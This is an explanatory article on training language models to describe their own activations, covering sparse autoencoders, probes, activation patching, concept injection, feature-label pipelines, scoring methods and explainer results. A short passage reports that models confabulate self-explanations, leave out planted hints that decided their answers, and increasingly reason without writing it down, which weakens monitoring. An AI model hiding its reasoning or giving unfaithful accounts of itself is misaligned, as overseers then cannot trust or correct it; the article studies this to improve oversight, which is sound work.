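# Training language models to describe their own internal features

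## What it means for a model to describe its own activations

A large language model processes text by computing with long lists of numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers can measure which inputs make a given part of a model respond, and how changing the numbers there affects the output. Since 2025, several research groups have asked models questions about their own internals, compared the answers with such measurements, and trained the models until the two agreed.

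Most of these studies use two models. The target is the model whose internals are being described, and it stays frozen throughout. The explainer, which writes the descriptions, usually starts as a copy of the target, but training changes it, so the activations it describes are no longer strictly its own. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They use "self-explaining" loosely because they think an explanation of the original pretrained model is more valuable than strict self-reference.

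### Activations, features and the tools that measure them

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, often several thousand numbers long, and carries it up through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write one layer as

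$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, Attn is the attention step, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Since layers communicate by adding to the stream, a researcher can add something to it too.

Suppose there is a direction $v$ in activation space for which the dot product $\langle h, v\rangle$ is large when the model reads "Tokyo", "NYC" or "Paris", and near zero on most other words. That direction is a feature, and a sensible label for it is "city names" (the example comes from Li, Guo and colleagues). We use a direction instead of a single neuron, which is one entry of $h$, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This may happen because models store more concepts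 than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation. Some concepts do not lie along straight lines, and a model with one direction that tracks cities may also represent cities in some other way.

Researchers usually find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its encoder turns $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, almost all of them zero, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them. Training minimises

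$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

so the SAE pays for a bad reconstruction and also pays, at a rate set by $\lambda$, for switching on many directions at once. Li, Guo and colleagues took their features from an existing SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It has about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation itself. The SAE supplies no words, though. Somebody has to look at the texts on which a feature is active and write "city names" next to it, and in practice that somebody is another language model.

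A probe tests only whether a model's activations contain particular information. For example, a researcher can train a small classifier to distinguish activations for tokens that are city names from activations for other tokens. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

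Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Given "Paris is the capital of", the model continues with "France". A researcher then runs the model on "Rome is the capital of", saves the activation for "Rome" at some layer, and reruns the first prompt with that activation in place of the one for "Paris". If the answer changes to "Italy", the saved activation carried information that the answer depends on.

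Concept injection adds a vector to an activation and leaves the rest of the activation in place. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model was answering a question about its own state. An experimenter could similarly add the city vector during a conversation about tax returns and ask the model whether it notices anything odd. The experimenter knows which vector was added, so the question has a correct answer.

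### Why anyone trains for this

A language model that has not been trained to describe its activations will still explain itself if asked. The explanation will usually sound fine, but nothing ensures that it matches the model's computation. MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s, could show a doctor the rule it had applied. A transformer has no such rule to show, but it can imitate the many explanations people give of themselves in its training text. Barez and colleagues list confabulation as one of the main ways self-explanations fail, as when a model that has memorised an answer offers a tidy derivation of it. Models also tend to leave a planted hint out of their explanations when it decided their answer.

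More conversation does not help, as Lindsey points out, since a genuine report and a confabulated one can consist of the same words. If a model says it was "thinking about cities", there is nothing to mark. But "this direction responds to city names" is a claim that anyone with access to the target can check, by running a large pile of text through it and seeing where the direction becomes active. Measured facts of this kind turn self-description into ordinary supervised learning. Li, Guo and colleagues minimise

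$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question about the target $\mathcal{M}$, $T$ is the measuring procedure that returns the right answer, and $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. Notice that an explainer can get this loss down without consulting anything internal. If it finds the right words by some other route, it scores just as well, and a good deal of the later research consists of attempts to tell the two cases apart.

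Training models to describe their activations also has a practical motive. Reading a model's written reasoning is an easy way to monitor it, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and points to OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, monitoring it requires reading them. An explainer that answers in English would let people do that without specialist tools. Barez and colleagues would treat its answers as hypotheses to test with other methods, and they rule out using a self-report to establish that a model has no hidden objective.

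### Three tasks that share a name

People use "self-report" and "introspection" for at least three different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

One form of self-description is describing a supplied vector. The researcher inserts the city direction into the explainer model's input, where a word would normally go, and asks what kind of text activates it. The correct answer is the feature's label. The explainer need not have been representing anything about cities before the question. This is closer to translation than to self-observation, although an explainer that is a copy of the target model has the advantage of already using the representations it has to describe.

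To test whether a model can report its current state, the experimenter injects a concept into the same computation that produces the answer, then asks whether the model detects anything and can name it. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, with no training for the task. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned the task through fine-tuning.

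Even a correct answer may not show much. Suppose someone steers a model towards saying "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model writes "I am thinking about love", which is accurate, but it did not recognize its state before it wrote the word "love". Lindsey instead asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought. Steering towards "love" does not in itself make the model more inclined to say "yes", so the model has to take some further step from the state to the answer.

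A model can also describe what caused an answer. Testing such a description involves removing or changing the supposed cause, rerunning the target model, and checking whether the answer changes. In the capitals example, a correct report would be that replacing Paris's activation with Rome's changes "France" to "Italy". Li, Guo and colleagues train explainers to predict the effects of such patches and of removing part of the prompt. The patching task overlaps with describing a supplied vector, because the explainer receives the replacement activation as part of the question, but it has to predict an outcome rather than produce a label. A model could be excellent at labelling features and still be unable to identify which ones affected its answer.

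### Earlier methods

Researchers were asking models to describe supplied vectors well before anyone had feature labels to train on. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into another prompt designed to make the model put the activation's contents into words. One such prompt is a string of repetitions (cat → cat, 135 → 135, hello → hello) ending in a question mark, where the saved activation goes. If the activation came from the word "Tokyo", the model should continue with "Tokyo". The paper also uses a related prompt to get descriptions of the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. On twelve factual and commonsense tasks, the method clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five more, with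 no training data.

Two months later, *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) used a very similar method on Llama-2-70B-Chat. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a request to repeat or summarise the message, and the activation replaces the placeholders. On descriptions of small text-game worlds, SelfIE recovered 60 to 80% of the information about objects' states, roughly as much as a probe trained on 100 labelled examples.

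A language model tends to keep going once it has started a sentence, which is a problem for any method of this kind. It may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction when the activation represents only Mount Everest. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem too, so they compared the probability of each word with and without the inserted activation, and credited the activation only with words it made more likely.

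Both methods rely on a model handling a kind of input that was not in its training, and they can be sensitive to settings such as the scale of the input vector. When Li, Guo and colleagues used SelfIE as a baseline, they tried each vector at five scales, up to fifty times its original size, and kept the best result.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) dealt with the unfamiliar input by training a decoder, itself a language model, to read it. They gave the target model an instruction, for example to reply with a brief touch of triumphant hubris, and saved its activations. Then they fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about those activations, such as how the assistant phrases its responses. This resembles how developers train language models to answer questions about images.

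A separate language model wrote both the instructions and the question-answer pairs, so the correct answer was a fact about the text the target had read, not a measurement of what an activation does. This leaves open whether such descriptions convey anything about the target beyond its input, a doubt Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) raise in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

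*Activation Oracles* (2025) criticizes the follow-ups to LatentQA as too narrow, since their explainers handle only SAE features or only a model's beliefs about its user, and trains on a wider mix of questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train without reference answers. One copy of the target model turns an activation into text, another turns the text back into an activation, and both are trained to make the reconstructed activation match the original. Li, Guo and colleagues instead take reference answers from interpretability measurements, so an explainer's answer of "city names" can be wrong.

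### A definition of introspection

Belinda Li, first author of the study with the city example, defines introspection for interpretability purposes in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). By her definition, a model is introspective if its explanations of itself show self-consistency, causality and privileged access. She gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux and then has to say why.

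Self-consistency means that the description matches what the model does, or how it does it. If the model leans towards whatever diagnosis the user suggested, it should say so. Causality means that changing either the description or what it describes also changes the other. Training the model to be less easily swayed should change its description, and training it to say that it ignores users' suggestions should stop those suggestions from affecting its diagnoses. Li grants that it may be impossible to enforce causality for every kind of intervention, and credits Sam Marks with the objection that training might break whatever mechanism produces the reports.

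A model $M_1$ has privileged access to itself if it explains itself better than another model $M_2$ explains it, when both have the same resources for training and answering and the same access to $M_1$'s inputs and outputs. If these conditions weren't equal, $M_1$ could meet the definition by simulating itself and describing the result, which another model could also do.

Lindsey's four criteria match Li's fairly well. Accuracy corresponds to self-consistency. Grounding, which requires that a different internal state would have led to a different description, corresponds to causality. Internality means that the model must not infer its state from its own earlier output. Li is a little more permissive and allows some written reasoning, provided that another model could not reconstruct the explanation from that reasoning alone. Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires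 the model to register the fact about its state internally before or while reporting it. Li omits this criterion because it has no obvious practical benefit. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it.

Suppose an explainer describes the city feature as "city names". It is self-consistent in the loose sense if that label is right. It meets at least part of the causal condition if it would have described a different vector differently. Privileged access requires that the explainer do better than a second model trained on the same labels. Li, Guo and colleagues report such a gap, while studies of some other kinds of self-report have found none.

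It is slightly odd that, under this definition, a model that describes itself perfectly is not introspective if an outsider could describe it equally well. This need not matter to someone who only wants correct descriptions, but it might matter to someone paying for the labels, since a model with an advantage in describing itself should need fewer of them.

Strictly speaking, a fine-tuned explainer with a frozen target describes an earlier version of itself. Barez and colleagues generally distinguish explainers that read another model's activations from introspective methods, but they admit that the line blurs when the explainer began as a copy of the target. Li points out a problem with training a model to describe itself as it currently is: each round of training can alter the internals that the labels describe, so researchers may have to remeasure them repeatedly. With a frozen target,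 they can measure the city feature once and use the same label throughout training.

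## Making the labels and scoring descriptions against them

Language models write labels such as "city names", test them, and often compare the explainer's answers with them. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

### Labels for SAE features

The first step is to find text that activates the feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through two open models and recorded which features were active. Even with this much text, about 15% of the features in one SAE with 131,000 features per layer never became active and 30% did so fewer than 200 times, leaving little or nothing to base a label on.

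Next, a language model reads some of the passages and proposes a description. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. For the city feature, the marks would fall on "Tokyo" in one passage and "Paris" in another. Labelling a million features this way cost about $200.

A model given only the passages where the feature is most active tends to write a specific label that doesn't fit the weaker examples, while passages from the whole range of activation strengths lead to a label that covers more but can be vague. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which "the word stop" is too broad a label and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Recent pipelines mix their examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*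 (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest passages plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds documents on which the feature is inactive.

The last step is to choose among candidate descriptions. A second language model, the simulator, reads a candidate and a passage and guesses how active the feature will be on each token. The best description is the one whose guesses track the real activations most closely. Li and colleagues write this as

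$$T_{\text{feat}}(\mathcal{M}, v, \ell) = \arg\max_E \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,\ell,t),\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\Big]$$

where $a_v(x,\ell,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle$ is the real activation of direction $v$ on token $t$ of passage $x$, $\hat a$ is the simulator's guess given description $E$, and $\mathrm{corr}_t$ is the Pearson correlation across the passage's tokens. Take the sentence "She flew from Tokyo to Paris on Monday". The city feature is active on two words. Given "city names", the simulator should pick out the same two. Given "travel", it would probably put some of its guess on "flew", and the correlation would drop.

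Li and colleagues trained on existing SAE labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions. They used the correlation to score the explainers' answers. They also trained their simulator on Neuronpedia labels, which may bias it slightly towards descriptions in that style.

### Labels for topic vectors

A researcher can avoid SAEs altogether by building vectors whose meaning is known in advance. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, did this for almost 50,000 Wikipedia topics. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" and saved the activation at layer 19 on the last token, where the model is about to start its reply. The vector for topic $k$ is then

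$$v_k = h_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

with $h_i$ the saved activation for topic $i$. All the prompts make the same request in the same format, so subtracting the mean removes most of what they have in common. What remains should mostly concern the topic.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote between 6 and 20 descriptions of each topic and was told to make each one identify the topic uniquely. For example, "Heinrich Heine, German poet of the 19th century" would be acceptable, but "German poet and writer of the 19th century" would be too general. Claude sometimes contradicted itself, as when some of its answers described "Left Ginza", part of the Mandaean scripture, as a district of Tokyo. To remove such cases, Claude then rated how consistently the descriptions referred to one topic. This left 49,637 of the 50,005 topics. Generating the descriptions cost about $300.

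These labels need no measurement because the experimenter chose the topic, and the same is true of injected concepts. The method also works on models for which nobody has published a good SAE, such as Qwen-2.5. But the label describes only the prompt, as in LatentQA, and leaves out anything else the vector may represent.

### Labels for patching experiments

Patching labels record what happened in an experiment. Li and colleagues build them from CounterFact, a dataset of factual sentences, in pairs that differ only in their subject. The Paris and Rome prompts from the capitals example are one such pair. Both continue with an instruction to answer with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown", so that the next token will be a country, or an admission of ignorance, and not some filler word. The procedure then goes like this:

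1. Run the target on the Paris prompt. It answers "France".
2. Run it on the Rome prompt and save the activations for the token "Rome" across a block of consecutive layers. Llama-3.1-8B has four blocks of eight layers, and Qwen3-8B has four blocks of nine.
3. Average the saved activations into a single vector $v$.
4. Run the Paris prompt again, putting $v$ in place of the activation for "Paris" at every layer of the block, and record the new answer.

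In symbols, with $x$ the Paris prompt, $x'$ the Rome prompt, $t$ the token position and $B$ the block,

$$v = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell \in B} h_{\ell,t}(x'), \qquad y = \mathcal{M}\big(x;\; h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow v \ \text{ for all } \ell \in B\big)$$

If $y$ is "Italy", the label is that the most likely output would change to Italy, and if $y$ is still "France", the label is that it would stay France. Replacing a whole block produces enough changed answers to train on, and averaging lets the explainer take just one vector as input. The intervention is a bit artificial, since the target never computed that average.

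The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the token, the layers and $v$, but not the Rome prompt, and must produce the label. The question is about what would happen if $v$ were "added" to the token, although the experiment replaces the activation. The explainer presumably learns from the training examples what "added" means here. Labels for deleting part of a prompt take the same "change" or "remain unchanged" form.

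The researchers can swap the activation at any token, including the words "is the capital of" and the countries in the list of options. "Egypt" is the same word in both prompts, but its activation differs because attention has brought in information about Paris or Rome. Most swaps don't change the answer, but swaps at a few combinations of token and layer always do. An explainer could learn those combinations, guess "unchanged" everywhere else, and score very well without reading $v$.

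Li and colleagues addressed this by balancing the data. They sampled roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers and limited how often any one combination of token and layer appears. Hiding the position from the explainer would not solve the problem. When they left the layer or the token out of the question, scores hardly changed, and Llama-3.1-8B learned to recover both from the vector and the text with 98.7% accuracy.

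The test set for Llama-3.1-8B is well balanced overall, with 2,843 changed and 2,757 unchanged answers, but the balance varies widely by kind of token and block. Swaps at the last token of the subject in the first block changed the answer in 449 of 478 test items, while swaps at the relation words in the last block changed it in only 22 of 370. Based on the published counts, always guessing the more common outcome for each kind of token and each block would be right on about 75% of the test items, if every option except the original answer is treated alike. A trained explainer without $v$ did about as well, scoring 73.9 on the changed-or-unchanged part of the answer, compared with 77.5 for an explainer that had the vector. A score in the seventies on this part is therefore weak evidence that an explainer has read the activation.

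### Scoring a description

The simplest way to score a feature description is to ask a language model whether it matches the label. Li and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini to rate each pair from 1 to 5, then convert the rating to a score between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.25. In the instructions' worked examples, "jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 against the label "music", and "dogs and cats" gets a 2 against "farm animals". The judge is instructed to choose 5 when the choice is between 4 and 5. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder version in which the judge answers only yes or no, and yes covers any description that is broader or narrower than the label or strongly associated with it. Both methods reward agreement with the label, so the explainer gets full marks for a wrong description if the label is wrong in the same way.

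The simulator score needs no label, because it applies the correlation in the formula above directly to the explainer's description. It can therefore be used on whole activations, which nobody has labelled. It rewards descriptions that let the simulator find the right tokens, but it can score broad ones too highly. EleutherAI points out that a simulator working from "the word stop" could mark every "stop" and still correlate well with the real activations. Neuronpedia's labels score only 43.3 out of 100 on the held-out features in Li and colleagues' test, so an explainer that scores in the forties does about as well as those labels.

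#### Detection and generation

Detection scoring treats a description as a classifier. A language model reads the description and a set of passages, and says on which of them the feature is active. Precision $P$ is the share of its "active" verdicts that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of active passages it finds, and the usual summary is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, detection takes about a sixth as many input tokens as simulation, partly because the model gives one verdict per passage instead of one per token. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place. Paulo and colleagues also compared several scores with human ratings. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

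The difficulty of the test depends on the inactive passages. If they are random, "travel" might pass as a label for the city feature, since few random passages mention either travel or cities. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds inactive passages on which a feature with a similar direction is active. It also has two models from different developers test each other's descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a finer test, in which the model has to guess how strongly each document activates the feature. But the same Gemini model writes and tests the descriptions, and a model may understand its own vague phrases better than anyone else would.

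In generation scoring, a language model writes new text to fit the description, and the researcher runs that text through the target model to see whether the feature becomes active. Pepper and colleagues ask for very short conversations and measure the hit rate, which is the share of conversations in which the feature is at all active on any token after the start-of-text token. One feature in their data had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which it shared with dozens of other features. Only 2% of the conversations written from that label activated it. The feature seems to respond to code that handles events, such as a function that runs when a user clicks a button, and hardly any of the snippets contained such code.

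Generation scoring gives high scores to descriptions that are too narrow. If a feature is active on "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", but the description mentions only "don't", a model given that description will write sentences containing "don't stop", and all of them will activate the feature. The score also ignores false alarms, so almost any description will score well for a feature that is active on many texts.

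The best description of a feature can therefore depend on which score is used. Pepper and colleagues generated six descriptions for each of 1,000 features in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and picked the best one separately for each score. For one feature, "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" had a detection F1 of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero, while "Windows operating system release history and timeline" had a detection F1 of zero and a hit rate of 100%. They explain the difference by distinguishing the feature's core from its periphery. Text about Windows history is the core and reliably activates the feature, so text written from the narrow description activates it too. The detection test also includes many looser cases, which the broad description covers and the narrow one excludes.

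Pepper and colleagues ranked features by how much the scores disagreed, so this example is among the most extreme they found. Still, such disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to report description quality as one number. Picking the best of six descriptions also risks rewarding one that scored well by luck, so they score the winner again with a new random seed and report only the second result.

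#### Scores for topics and patches

Descriptions of topic vectors are scored by retrieval. A separate model turns the explainer's description into a vector and compares it with corresponding vectors for all the topics. Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the correct topic ranks first, and recall@100 is the share in which it ranks in the first hundred. This rewards descriptions that name the topic or something specific to it, because "a German poet" would also fit every other German poet on the list.

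Patching has recorded outcomes, so it needs no judge. Has-changed F1 covers only whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues compute F1 separately for "changed" and "unchanged" and average the two, so that an explainer which always says "unchanged" gets about 33 on balanced data, although it is right half the time. Content match covers only which country the target names after the swap, and exact match requires both parts. Suppose the swap changed "France" to "Italy":

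| Explainer's answer | Changed or not | Content | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| would change to Italy | right | right | right |
| would change to Spain | right | wrong | wrong |
| would remain unchanged from Italy | wrong | right | wrong |
| would remain unchanged from France | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Exact match is the hardest of the three to achieve by guessing from position, because the explainer must also identify the country the vector points to.

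### How reliable the labels and the judge are

Li and colleagues checked their judge against one human annotator. The annotator saw 100 pairs of descriptions, each description next to its label, and said which one fitted its label better or whether they were equally good. The judge's scores implied the same preference in 64 pairs. The paper also reports 81.25% agreement with partial credit for near misses. For example, if the annotator called a tie and the judge's two scores differed by 0.25, the pair counted as three quarters correct. The annotator and the judge preferred opposite descriptions in only 3 pairs. These results are decent evidence for using the judge to compare explainers over many features, but weaker evidence for trusting its score on any one feature. They also don't show that a score of 0.75 from the judge means the same as a 0.75 from a person.

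They then examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. Only about 28% were unexplained errors by the explainer. In 43.5%, the label described the activating text vaguely or wrongly, and in 11% the judge had made a mistake. The remaining 18% involved features active on less than 0.001% of tokens, which leaves too few examples to characterise them. One of the bad labels was for a feature active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly wrote that the feature marks comparisons or contrasts, but it scored zero because Neuronpedia's label referred to computational or algorithmic processes.

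It would be tempting to conclude that the true scores are higher than the reported ones, as Li and colleagues suggest. But they looked only at zeros. Nobody examined the descriptions with full marks for cases in which the explainer had reproduced a bad label, and an explainer trained on thousands of such labels has every reason to do that. (Some explainers do end up better than their labels, because training averages out part of the noise.)

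Meng and colleagues instead inspected a random sample of 200 features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. The sample comes from one SAE at one layer, and other SAEs may be better, but the figure is alarming for anyone planning to use the labels as correct answers.

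To address this, Meng and colleagues filter the pairs. A language model rates how consistent each feature's examples are and how specific the label is, and checks the label against each example. They keep a pair for training if both ratings are at least 4 out of 5 and the label fits at least 87.5% of the examples. They looked through 50 of the remaining pairs and found them generally sound. However, they filter the test features in the same way, so their results apply to features that were easy to label. An explainer's score on that set is little evidence of how well it describes the many features with no clear pattern.

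Labels of ordinary quality are also poor predictors outside a balanced test. In a follow-up to the work of Paulo and colleagues, EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B a feature's label and a passage, and asked whether the feature was active on the last token. Using labels based on the full range of examples, the model identified 42% of the active features, and the ones it identified tended to be the most strongly active. It correctly classified 90% of the inactive features, but only about 50 of the SAE's 131,000 features are active at any moment, so a 10% error rate produces about 13,000 false alarms. When the model was told that a feature was active and asked to predict how strongly, its predictions correlated with the actual strength at only 0.1 to 0.2.

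### What a feature label leaves out

Even a perfect label of this kind describes only the text that activates a feature, not what the model does once the feature is active. The model might use a "city names" feature to answer questions about capitals or to decide on a capital letter, or it might not use the feature at all.

Some features make sense only in terms of their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a small research model, that is active on various function words and punctuation marks. A label based on the activating text would be useless. But the feature raises the probability of "her", "she" and "herself" as the next word, so it is sensibly described as promoting female pronouns. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation.

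To score descriptions of that kind, they strengthen the feature while the target is writing and then ask whether the resulting text makes the description more probable to another model:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature strengthened})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

where $z$ is the description. They compare features only at equal strengths of intervention, since a strong enough push makes any model repeat itself in a way that is trivial to describe. Features with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with good ones. Some of the features that look meaningless from their inputs may therefore just have the wrong kind of label.

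An explainer trained on Neuronpedia labels learns to describe which inputs activate a feature, because that is what the labels cover. It may well give a fluent answer when asked what effect the city feature has, but its training never tested such answers. Patching labels describe effects, but each covers only one prompt, token and block of layers. An "unchanged" label also does not prove that the target model ignores the information. By the last block, attention may already have copied "Paris" to later tokens, in which case replacing the original is too late to change the answer.

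## Training the explainer: fine-tuning the model or adding a small adapter

There are two main ways to train an explainer on vectors and their labels. Li and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the target model to produce the labels. Pepper and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small adapter that adjusts each vector before it enters the model. Both start from SelfIE, the untrained method of putting a vector where a word would go and asking the model what the word means.

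### Why the untrained method is fragile

An SAE gives the direction of the "city names" feature, but whoever inserts it into a prompt has to choose the vector's length. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-explaining SAE features* that this choice matters a great deal. They asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for the meaning of a word, replaced the word with a feature, and repeated this at 32 scales between 0 and 200. At low scales the answers contradicted one another, and at high scales they became generic, to the point of explaining that a word is something people use to refer to things.

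The likely reason is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so a short vector soon becomes small relative to the additions, while a very long one overwhelms them. Some range of lengths in between usually works, but it differs from feature to feature and can be narrow.

A wrong scale is also hard to notice, because the model still writes good English. For example, feature 41101 in Pepper and colleagues' data relates to event handling, though its label mentions only completing a code snippet. The untrained method described it at scale 1 as "a small hill or mound of earth", at scale 2 as a device that detects and reports an event, and at scale 3 as a formal meeting. All three descriptions read like dictionary entries. Text written from the second activated the feature 17% of the time, and text written from the other two hardly ever did.

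Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a way to pick the scale automatically. One of their measures is the cosine similarity between the feature and the model's activation at layer 16, on the last token of the prompt. If this stays low, the vector has probably got lost, but it keeps rising even after the answers have become generic. The entropy of the answer's first token, which is high when the model is unsure how to begin, helps to detect that second failure. They normalise both and combine them as

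$$\text{composite}(s) = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity}(s) - (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{entropy}(s)$$

where $s$ is the scale and $\alpha$ a weight set by hand. The best scale lands in the top three far more often with this score than with either measure alone. That still leaves someone with three answers to read.

The method can work quite well when the scale is right. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked by hand 100 features for which another model had flagged a disagreement between the self-explanation and the Neuronpedia label. By their stricter standard, both were right for 29 features, only the label for 21, and only the self-explanation for 20. GPT-3.5 had written those labels from a handful of examples, so they were not a strong baseline. Still, the untrained model did about as well without seeing any examples, which suggests that the vector often contains enough information and that the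 difficulty is getting the model to use it.

A better scale does not fix every problem. One feature in Gemma 2B is active on words that begin with "Char", but the model described it in terms of gifts (charity) and pleasant things (charming), without identifying the spelling rule. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong et al., 2026) reports another problem, in which familiar associations can override what an inserted activation contains about its context. For example, if the activation for "apple" came from a story about blue apples, the model might describe an ordinary red one.

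### Fine-tuning on feature labels

Li and colleagues deal with the unfamiliar input by training the explainer on it. They take a feature's direction $v$ from layer $\ell$ of the target and place it in the explainer's input, between two marker tokens, where the embedding of a word would normally go. Around it they put one of six short prompts, such as a question about what $v$ means at layer $\ell$. The general loss for training explainers, a cross-entropy, here takes the form

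$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = -\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(E \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell\big)\right]$$

where $E$ is the label. For the city feature, the loss is small if the explainer gives high probability to "city" as the first word and to "names" as the next one.

$\Pi_\ell$ is a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors into vectors the explainer can take. A copy of the target does not need one. Llama-3.1-70B does, because its activations are twice as wide as those of the 8B model, and it learns a separate projection for each layer of the target along with the rest of the training. (Qwen3-8B gets projections too, although its activations are exactly as wide as Llama-3.1-8B's.)

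Feeding a vector from layer 20 into the bottom of the network makes sense because a word's embedding is the first value of the residual stream, so the vector returns to the same running sum it came from, only earlier. Li and colleagues also tried to explain vectors from other parts of the target model, but their explainers struggled. The researchers suspect that a vector has to go back into the same kind of place it came from.

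The training features come from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and the labels from Neuronpedia. Li and colleagues kept back 50 features from each layer for testing, or 1,550 in all, since Neuronpedia had none for one of the 32 layers. With so many features to train on, many test features have a close relative in the training set, and an explainer could do well by remembering it. They therefore compare the explainer with a nearest-neighbour lookup,

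$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{NN}}(v) = D\Big(\arg\max_{v_i \in S_{\text{train}}} \langle v_i, v\rangle\Big)$$

which finds the training feature $v_i$ most similar to $v$ and returns its label, $D(v_i)$. All scores below are out of 100.

| Method | Judge score, SAE features | Simulator score, SAE features | Simulator score, whole activations | Simulator score, activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
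| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA adapter | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The trained explainer beats the lookup by about 18 points on the judge score, so it has learned something more general than a list of labels. Its 36-point lead over SelfIE is harder to interpret. SelfIE scores far below the lookup on the judge score but beats it on all three simulator scores. The lookup has an advantage with the judge because it returns Neuronpedia labels, which are written in the style of the reference answer, whereas SelfIE writes dictionary definitions. Some of what the explainer learned is probably the style of the labels. On the simulator score it leads SelfIE by only about 9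 points for SAE features and 6 for whole activations, though SelfIE had five attempts per vector and the explainer had one.

The last two columns show results for kinds of vectors that the explainer never saw in training. The whole activations come from web text, and the differences come from pairs of prompts like the ones about Paris and Rome. An explainer trained only on SAE features still does better than either baseline on both kinds.

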